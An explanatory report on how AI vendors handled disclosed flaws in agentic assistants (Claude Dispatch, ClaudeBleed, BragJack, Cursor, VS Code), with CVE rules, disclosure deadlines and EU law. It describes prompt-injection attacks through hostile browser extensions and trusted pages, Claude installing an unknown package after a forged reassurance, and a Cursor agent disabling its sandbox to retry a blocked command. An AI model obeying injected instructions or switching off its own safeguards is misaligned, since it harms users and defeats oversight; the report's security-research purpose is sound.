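The attack described in The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) required the victim to have an extension that could run scripts on claude.ai, be signed in to both the website and Claude Desktop, and have Dispatch turned on. The computer also had to be awake with the application open. The extension didn't have to be malicious from the start, since an attacker could also use a compromised update or a security flaw in a legitimate extension.

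In Forever's test, a script sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognise the package, but went ahead after another message in the user's name reassured it. The approval prompts didn't stop the installation because they appeared in a web page that the extension controlled. The package then opened the Calculator app, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could have run any program.

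This attack goes further than ClaudeBleed, in which the attacker could act only through the browser. Weizman says the attack could also cross between computers signed in to the same Claude account, so a malicious extension on someone's home computer might run programs on their work laptop. Forever ran its test on a single computer, so an attack across computers is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

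Forever reported the flaw on 14 May. According to Forever, Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report because Anthropic staff had already found the problem. On 13 October Anthropic told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The attack still worked in early November. Anthropic had just updated its help page for Dispatch but hadn't mentioned a retirement.

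Lyons wrote in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that the company had "taken no action to close the hole". That was true of the flaw itself, but Anthropic had stopped offering Dispatch to new users, which limited the number of people at risk. The sources don't connect this decision to Forever's report.

On 2 December, TuttoTech's *Anthropic dice addio a Dispatch* (2026) reported that Anthropic had emailed users to say Dispatch's shutdown should start on 7 December, nearly seven months after the flaw was reported. The date may vary between accounts. Users receive a notice in the application a week beforehand and can keep using Dispatch until the cut-off, so those who rely on it remain exposed until then unless they turn it off sooner.

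Once the shutdown reaches an account, nobody can send new tasks through Dispatch, so this route of attack should close completely. A patch might have left another way in, as Anthropic's first fix for ClaudeBleed did. But users lose the feature, and they had already waited months without a fix. TuttoTech presents the change as a move to a newer feature called Projects and doesn't mention security, so Anthropic might have retired Dispatch even without the flaw.

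Projects also lets people ask Claude to work on their computer, but it's unclear whether it checks the source of a request more carefully than Dispatch did. Weizman says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but Forever hasn't published a test of either. If he is right, Anthropic has removed Dispatch but kept other features that also trust a signed-in web session.

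### What a duplicate closure hides

Anthropic closed the reports of ClaudeBleed, the forged click and ThisBash as duplicates. This is acceptable in itself, because bug bounty programmes generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and engineers can work more efficiently when they track reports with the same cause together.

When a vendor closes a report as a duplicate, the researcher usually can't see the original report, so they can't tell how old it is or whether anyone is working on it. Anthropic closed Manifold's report because the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem. It then marked its internal report on the fix as resolved before 9 June, but the code was unchanged in July. The Hacker News said outsiders couldn't tell whether "resolved" meant a fix was coming or Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining risk.

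The closures also make Anthropic's response look faster than it was. Nine days passed between LayerX's report and version 1.0.70, but Anthropic had received an earlier report of ClaudeBleed, on a date that isn't public. Similarly, Anthropic had found ThisBash internally before Forever reported it.

Grouping reports can also delay a small fix until a large one is ready. Manifold says that one line of code would reject forged clicks. A complete fix for ClaudeBleed would take more work, because Claude in Chrome would have to verify which script sent each message. LayerX suggests signed messages and approvals that are valid for only one action. Anthropic could have shipped the one-line fix first, although a hostile extension might still have tricked the user into clicking by changing what the page displayed.

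### BragJack across five products

In September 2026 Forever published BragJack, an attack on the assistants in five browser products. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that each assistant has a component in the browser that can see pages and take actions, and a model on the vendor's servers that decides what to do. The browser component accepts commands from a web page the vendor controls, such as gemini.google.com. A malicious extension could alter that page and send commands through it.

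The attacker's extension had to be running in the victim's browser already, with permissions to change web pages and network traffic. Many ad blockers have permission to change web pages, so a user might not find that request suspicious.

| Product | What the extension could do | Public record of a fix | CVE | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Read local files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots | Early January 2026 | CVE-2026-0628 | $7,000 |
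| Edge | Control the AI agent | 2 July 2026 | CVE-2026-55945 | $5,000 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, take screenshots | No date or version | None | $7,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | No date or version | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | No date or version | None | $600 |

Google and Microsoft have documented their fixes, while the findings about the other three products rest on Forever's account. The consultancy Ankura (2026) wrote in a threat bulletin that vendors had patched the flaws, but it gave no versions or dates for Comet, Opera Neon or Claude. The bounties suggest that Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic accepted the reports, but a company can pay a researcher before it ships a fix. These three products may have been patched, but their users can't look up which version is safe.

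Ankura adds that prompts could reach Claude's side panel through a trusted marketing page. This was at least the third trusted page that researchers had used to send Claude instructions, after the CAPTCHA page and claude.ai itself. The published accounts don't give a date for Forever's report, so Anthropic may have received it before or after introducing the nine fixed tasks.

Training a model to resist prompt injection offers limited protection against BragJack, because the hostile instructions arrive through the channel the model associates with the user or vendor, rather than in a web page or email that it is trained to treat as untrusted. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has warned more generally that a privileged assistant could let attackers send commands to the core of the browser. Preventing this mostly depends on ordinary software checking where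 a command came from before it reaches the assistant.

### How well the pattern holds

The Claude cases fit fairly well with the explanation that vendors patch coding errors quickly but struggle with design flaws. The bugs Koi reported had specific causes, and Anthropic fixed its own code in 56 and 20 days. ClaudeBleed and ThisBash came from letting a web page direct a more powerful program. Anthropic narrowed ClaudeBleed and chose to retire the feature behind ThisBash. These are only a few cases, though, and researchers have more reason to publicise a refused fix than a routine one.

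The forged click is the clearest exception, because the flaw was a missing check in one piece of code, yet it remained through eight releases. Chrome is the opposite exception. Its assistant also followed instructions from a web page, but Google fixed the attack without withdrawing the assistant. Google may have closed only the route that Forever used, but it gave users a patch with a specific release date.

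Other exceptions come from the browsers built into AI coding tools, which let an assistant preview a project. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws that Forever found in five such tools. GitHub Copilot could display a false web address because it checked only that the text looked like an address. GitHub fixed this on 13 October, before Forever filed a report, which fits the pattern for coding errors.

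VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also appears to have had a coding error. It restricted a local page to its own project folder, but not the background scripts that the page started. If a developer opened a file in a hostile project, the attacker could read the rest of the disk. Microsoft declined the report because the developer would already have told VS Code to trust the project. Weizman replied that AI tools are unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had no folder restriction, and OpenAI hadn't answered Forever's report after three months. Neither tool had a fix on 29 October.

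Cursor fixed a less clear-cut flaw much faster, releasing a patch in three weeks, although it never replied to the researchers. A web page showed the user a harmless-looking button that concealed a command for the agent. The user had to press Enter to approve the command, and when Cursor's sandbox blocked it, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again. The attack depended on the model's behaviour and didn't work every time, and vendors often call flaws of this kind unfixable.

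What the attacker needs beforehand explains some of these cases better. A malicious web page could start the attacks on Claude's desktop extensions, Claude in Chrome (in ShadowPrompt), Cursor and Copilot, and the vendors fixed all four. ClaudeBleed, the forged click and ThisBash required a hostile browser extension, while the attacks on VS Code and Codex required a project the user had agreed to trust. It makes sense for vendors to first fix flaws that any website can exploit, but there are exceptions here too. Google and Microsoft fixed BragJack in Chrome and Edge, although it required a hostile extension. Anthropic declined LayerX's calendar report, although the attacker only had to send an invitation to someone with the right tools.

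A vendor's decision may also depend on how a researcher presents a flaw or who reviews it. Claude Desktop's built-in browser had a weakness like the one in VS Code. Forever reported it on 23 July, and Anthropic declined the report because a prompt asks users to trust a project. Another security company, Noma, filed a report the next day, and Anthropic accepted it as valid. Help Net Security listed only Codex and VS Code as still open in late October, which implies that Anthropic had fixed Claude Desktop by then. If the two reports described the same flaw, Anthropic fixed a flaw that it had first said was covered by the user's consent.

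## How the disputes are handled in public

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers keep a flaw private so that the vendor can fix it before attackers find out. If the vendor declines to fix it, researchers no longer have that reason to keep it private. LayerX and OX Security both published after Anthropic had declined to fix the flaws they had reported, so the public learned of the problems with no patch planned.

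### Disclosure deadlines

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, advises vendors on how to receive reports and publish advisories. It doesn't set a fixed deadline for publishing flaws, so researchers usually follow one set by another organization. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and vendors, publishes flaws after 45 days by default, whether or not a patch is available. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a shorter wait if a flaw is being actively exploited, or a longer one if fixing it requires a change to an established standard.

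Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch under its *90+30 policy*. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the patch. A vendor that is nearly ready can ask for 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

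When a vendor refuses to issue a patch, Google's Project Zero opens its report to the public, labels it "WontFix" and adds an assessment of the vendor's response. The team then treats the problem as an ordinary bug, which people can normally discuss freely (Google Project Zero, 2019). A vendor would find it hard to object, since it would have to argue that the behaviour is too dangerous to describe but safe enough to leave unfixed. The security company VulnCheck normally allows 120 days, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* warns that this timetable may lapse if the vendor says it won't act.

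A researcher may still have agreed not to disclose a flaw. Some bug bounty programmes prohibit publication, and VulnCheck refuses to take part in those that do. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of any non-disclosure agreement before reporting a flaw.

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws does little to help attackers, because a typical report covers only one step of a longer attack and a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. By July 2025 the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, or about 4.5%. That count includes only reports marked "New" or "Fixed", so it doesn't measure what happens when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw.

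The argument doesn't transfer well to LayerX's calendar attack, which consisted of ordinary English sentences and had no patch coming. Project Zero itself says that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer design flaws and other problems that take little extra work. But someone who reads about the calendar attack can switch off the command runner the same day, whereas users can often do little about a bug deep in an operating system until a patch arrives. That makes publication easier to defend, as long as the researcher explains what users can do.

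### Who can assign a CVE

The CVE Program authorises several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign CVEs. Many are vendors that cover their own products, and others include researchers, government teams and bug bounty companies. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose remit best fits the flaw gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE. That CNA is often the vendor, so the company that declined a report may also be the first to decide whether the reported flaw gets a CVE.

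A flaw can get a CVE number even if the vendor won't assign one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign a CVE or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the number. For a flaw that isn't public yet, the researcher has to go through the CVE program's dispute process if the vendor denies that a vulnerability exists. If the vendor accepts the flaw but won't assign a CVE, the researcher can skip that process and ask a backup organisation, called a CNA of last resort, to do it.

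One such organisation is MITRE, the non-profit that also acts as the program's secretariat. If the supplier is unwilling to request a CVE, MITRE accepts a request from the flaw's discoverer, provided the claim is valid under the program's rules. CERT/CC assigns CVEs in cases it coordinates if the vendor declines to.

In January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a case in which a vendor had initially denied that a report described a vulnerability. Another CNA took up the dispute for the researcher, MITRE put the two organisations in contact, and the second CNA eventually published the record. The minutes (CVE Board, 2026) omit the companies' names. Board members acknowledged that unclear wording leads people to misunderstand the 72-hour rule, which they said applies only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. They also complained that disputes depend on email threads between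 several organisations, which makes cases slow and hard to track.

A researcher who loses a dispute can appeal to a higher level. The first version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* (2022) allowed a dispute to go from a Root to a Top-Level Root and occasionally to a Council of Roots. If the Council chose not to intervene, the Top-Level Root's decision was final. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists a second version in effect since July 2025, so some details may have changed. Red Hat, a Root, directs further appeals to MITRE.

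Vendors can dispute a published record too. A CNA or the program's secretariat then adds a "disputed" tag and must explain the disagreement in the record. The tag can stay indefinitely, according to the program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. A "rejected" record, by contrast, is no longer valid. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* concludes that the tag is no "death sentence". For 2023, runZero counted 126 records that still carried the tag and 17 that had been rejected after a dispute. For 2024 it counted 105 and 82, which is less encouraging for a researcher whose record a vendor disputes.

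Some appeals come from researchers with a weak case. A maintainer of the download tool curl, bagder, described a reporter who appealed to MITRE after the project decided that a flaw didn't merit a CVE. Another person in the conversation joked that everyone wants a CVE to list on their CV.

### Whether the declined reports qualify

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, a vendor can't rule out a CVE simply because it made no explicit security promise. The organizations that assign CVEs also can't refuse one solely because the product uses AI, but they shouldn't normally assign one when someone bypasses an inherently imperfect detection method. A new wording that gets past a prompt-injection filter would not usually qualify on its own, which supports the vendors'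 complaint about treating every wording as a separate flaw.

Whether the calendar attack qualifies for a CVE depends largely on whether Claude Desktop's approval prompts were off by default, which LayerX and Anthropic have left unclear. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but not if an authorised user made a well-documented change to a safer default. Anthropic therefore has a good argument against a CVE if LayerX's tester had to tell Claude Desktop to stop asking for approval, but LayerX has the better argument if installing the extension was enough. A CNA that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign a CVE, which also helps LayerX's case.

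Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor the advisory from Monachus Solutions gives a CVE for the calendar attack. It's unclear whether LayerX requested one.

OX's finding led to CVEs for individual products, but OX's advisory lists none for the MCP kits. The CVE Program's rules would normally lead to this result. When several products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality, each gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use that functionality. OX's code examples include a secure way, in which the developer sets the command in advance. The lack of a CVE for the kits therefore doesn't show that the CVE Program considered their design safe.

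OX could argue that letting the kit run any command is an insecure default. That argument was probably stronger in April, because the MCP project has since documented some of the risks of STDIO, and CNAs may decide that a well-documented, widely known default isn't a vulnerability.

### What a missing CVE means for defenders

Companies use vulnerability scanners to compare the software on their machines with databases of known flaws, most of which are identified by CVE number. Most scanners won't report a flaw that has no CVE. The flaw also won't have an NVD score or an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit it, and many companies use these to decide what to fix first. A security team that relied on its scanner could have Claude Desktop and Desktop Commander on hundreds of laptops and never receive an alert about the calendar attack.

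A CVE would be of limited help because every record must name an affected product. Naming Claude Desktop would set off alerts for people who had never installed a command runner, while naming Desktop Commander would flag software that worked as advertised. Companies would still need their own inventory of which extensions people use together.

A scanner can find an old version of Flowise or LiteLLM that has the STDIO flaw, but it can't find the same flaw in a company's own application. Developers have to check for themselves whether untrusted input can reach the startup command.

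### How publicity changes the argument

Researchers often give their findings names, such as ClaudeBleed and ShadowPrompt. A name gives people a way to refer to a flaw that has no CVE. But "ClaudeBleed" also recalls Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of many internet servers, and ClaudeBleed is a much narrower threat because it first needs a hostile browser extension. A name also doesn't specify a version, so people may keep using it after a partial fix has changed what an attacker can do.

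Infosecurity Magazine's headline on the calendar attack ended with "Anthropic Declines Fix". In the article, Roy Paz of LayerX said the company had "decided not to fix it at this time", which leaves open a later fix. The article also says at the start that the flaw "was allocated" the maximum severity rating, but mentions only near the end that Paz allocated it himself.

Infosecurity Magazine updated the article a day after LayerX's announcement to add comments from Anthropic. The article doesn't mark the new passages, but they probably include the spokesperson's claim that the user must have allowed the tools to run without prompts. If so, the first readers didn't learn that the two companies disagreed about the test itself.

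Repetition can make one company's claims look like several independent findings. The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry on the calendar attack repeats LayerX's figures and refers to "realized harm potential", which confuses actual harm with possible harm. The entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but a reader who sees only the classification could think an international body confirmed an attack on real users. By contrast, The Hacker News examined the code of Claude in Chrome and added evidence that hadn't come from Manifold Security or Anthropic.

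Vendors can also influence a dispute by editing their documents. The MCP project added warnings about STDIO to its security guidance in the months after OX's report. Someone who reads only the current page might think developers had those warnings all along. The CVE Program avoids this problem with its own rules by publishing a revision history and never applying changes retroactively to existing records.

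### Weighing researchers and vendors with something to sell

LayerX, OX and most of the other companies behind these reports sell security products, so frightening findings are good publicity for them. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer. The proposal is sensible, but Paz's company sells one of those layers. AI vendors save engineering time and avoid embarrassment when they call a flaw expected behaviour.

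These motives are a reason to check particular claims. Researchers can usually exaggerate most easily when they estimate a flaw's scale and severity, and vendors when they describe what users agreed to or how completely they have fixed a flaw.

| Claim | Who benefits | What would let outsiders check it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw affects 10,000 users | Researcher | How the researcher counted them, and how many had the vulnerable combination |
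| The severity is 10.0 | Researcher | The full CVSS vector |
| The attack works reliably | Researcher | The number of attempts and successes, with the model version |
| The user allowed it | Vendor | The test machine's settings and the product's defaults at the time |
| This is expected behaviour | Vendor | A public document dated before the report |
| The flaw is fixed | Vendor | A version number and a repeat of the original test |

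Statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more trust. For example, LayerX warned that small changes in wording can alter what a model does, and Anthropic admitted that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection.

Vendors often withhold the details that outsiders need. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on Manifold's review of 59 public incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. Companies took a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclose an incident. They fully explained the root cause in only 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold sells AI security, and these incidents are different from flaws reported by researchers. But others can repeat the count because it is based on public disclosures.

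### What EU law requires

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that, until recently, companies mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products.

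According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and, in all but exceptional cases, to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time.

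The European Union (2026) counts a flaw as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own computer doesn't meet that test. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises how the Commission's guidance treats flaws that manufacturers already knew about, and the table shows how that guidance applies to the kinds of case in dispute.

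| Situation | Must the manufacturer report it now? |
|---|---|
| A researcher demonstrates a flaw, and nobody is known to have exploited it | No |
| The manufacturer already knew of the exploitation before 11 September 2026 | No |
| It knew of the flaw before that date but learned of the exploitation afterwards | Yes |
| Attackers exploit a third-party component, but not in this manufacturer's product | No, though it may report voluntarily |

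The calendar attack falls in the first row, since there is no public evidence that anyone has used it against a victim. If such evidence emerged, Anthropic might have to act quickly. Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a media report can trigger the deadline.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) appears to cover Claude Desktop, because it applies to commercial software that people install on their own devices. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance on the Act explicitly includes browser extensions, which would bring in Claude in Chrome. Ordinary websites are outside the Act unless they support a covered product. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs in order to work. Claude Desktop can't do much without the language model, which runs on Anthropic's servers, so the model is probably covered too.

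Third-party extensions are harder to classify. A company that sells an extension in the EU would normally count as its manufacturer. But the Act excludes free and open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise, and many MCP servers are hobby projects of this kind. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, and the Linux Foundation might fall into this group because of its role in MCP.

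The guidance on third-party components covers parts that a manufacturer builds into its product, but Claude users add extensions later. If attackers exploited a calendar connector and a command runner together, Anthropic might argue that its own product contained no vulnerability. That argument could fail because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and the definition doesn't depend on the vendor's threat model.

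The Act doesn't yet require manufacturers to fix a flaw that nobody has exploited. Jones Day (2026) notes that most of the Act's obligations apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities, including by fixing them, throughout a product's support period. Annex I also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, in most cases, with secure default settings.

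Manufacturers will also have to assess risks based on a product's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable use". Addleshaw Goddard points out that the result may differ from what a company's own appetite for risk would suggest. A vendor can easily foresee that users will ask an assistant to check the calendar and take care of things, so it may find it harder to dismiss such a case as outside its threat model. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, however, and no court has yet applied these duties to an AI assistant.

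### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who probe other people's software can face lawsuits or prosecution under computer-misuse laws. Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the vendor's rules. Piao and colleagues say this gives "some degree" of protection and treat it as a separate part of a disclosure policy. More than a third of the AI vendors in their study had no public channel for reporting flaws, so researchers are unlikely to find a safe harbour with those vendors.

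This promise binds only the vendor that makes it, and LayerX's test involved an assistant from Anthropic, a calendar from Google and a command runner from a third developer. Researchers face less legal risk when they use their own computers and accounts, as they can for an attack like LayerX's. OX ran commands on six live services, for which it would have needed permission or a safe harbour from each operator.
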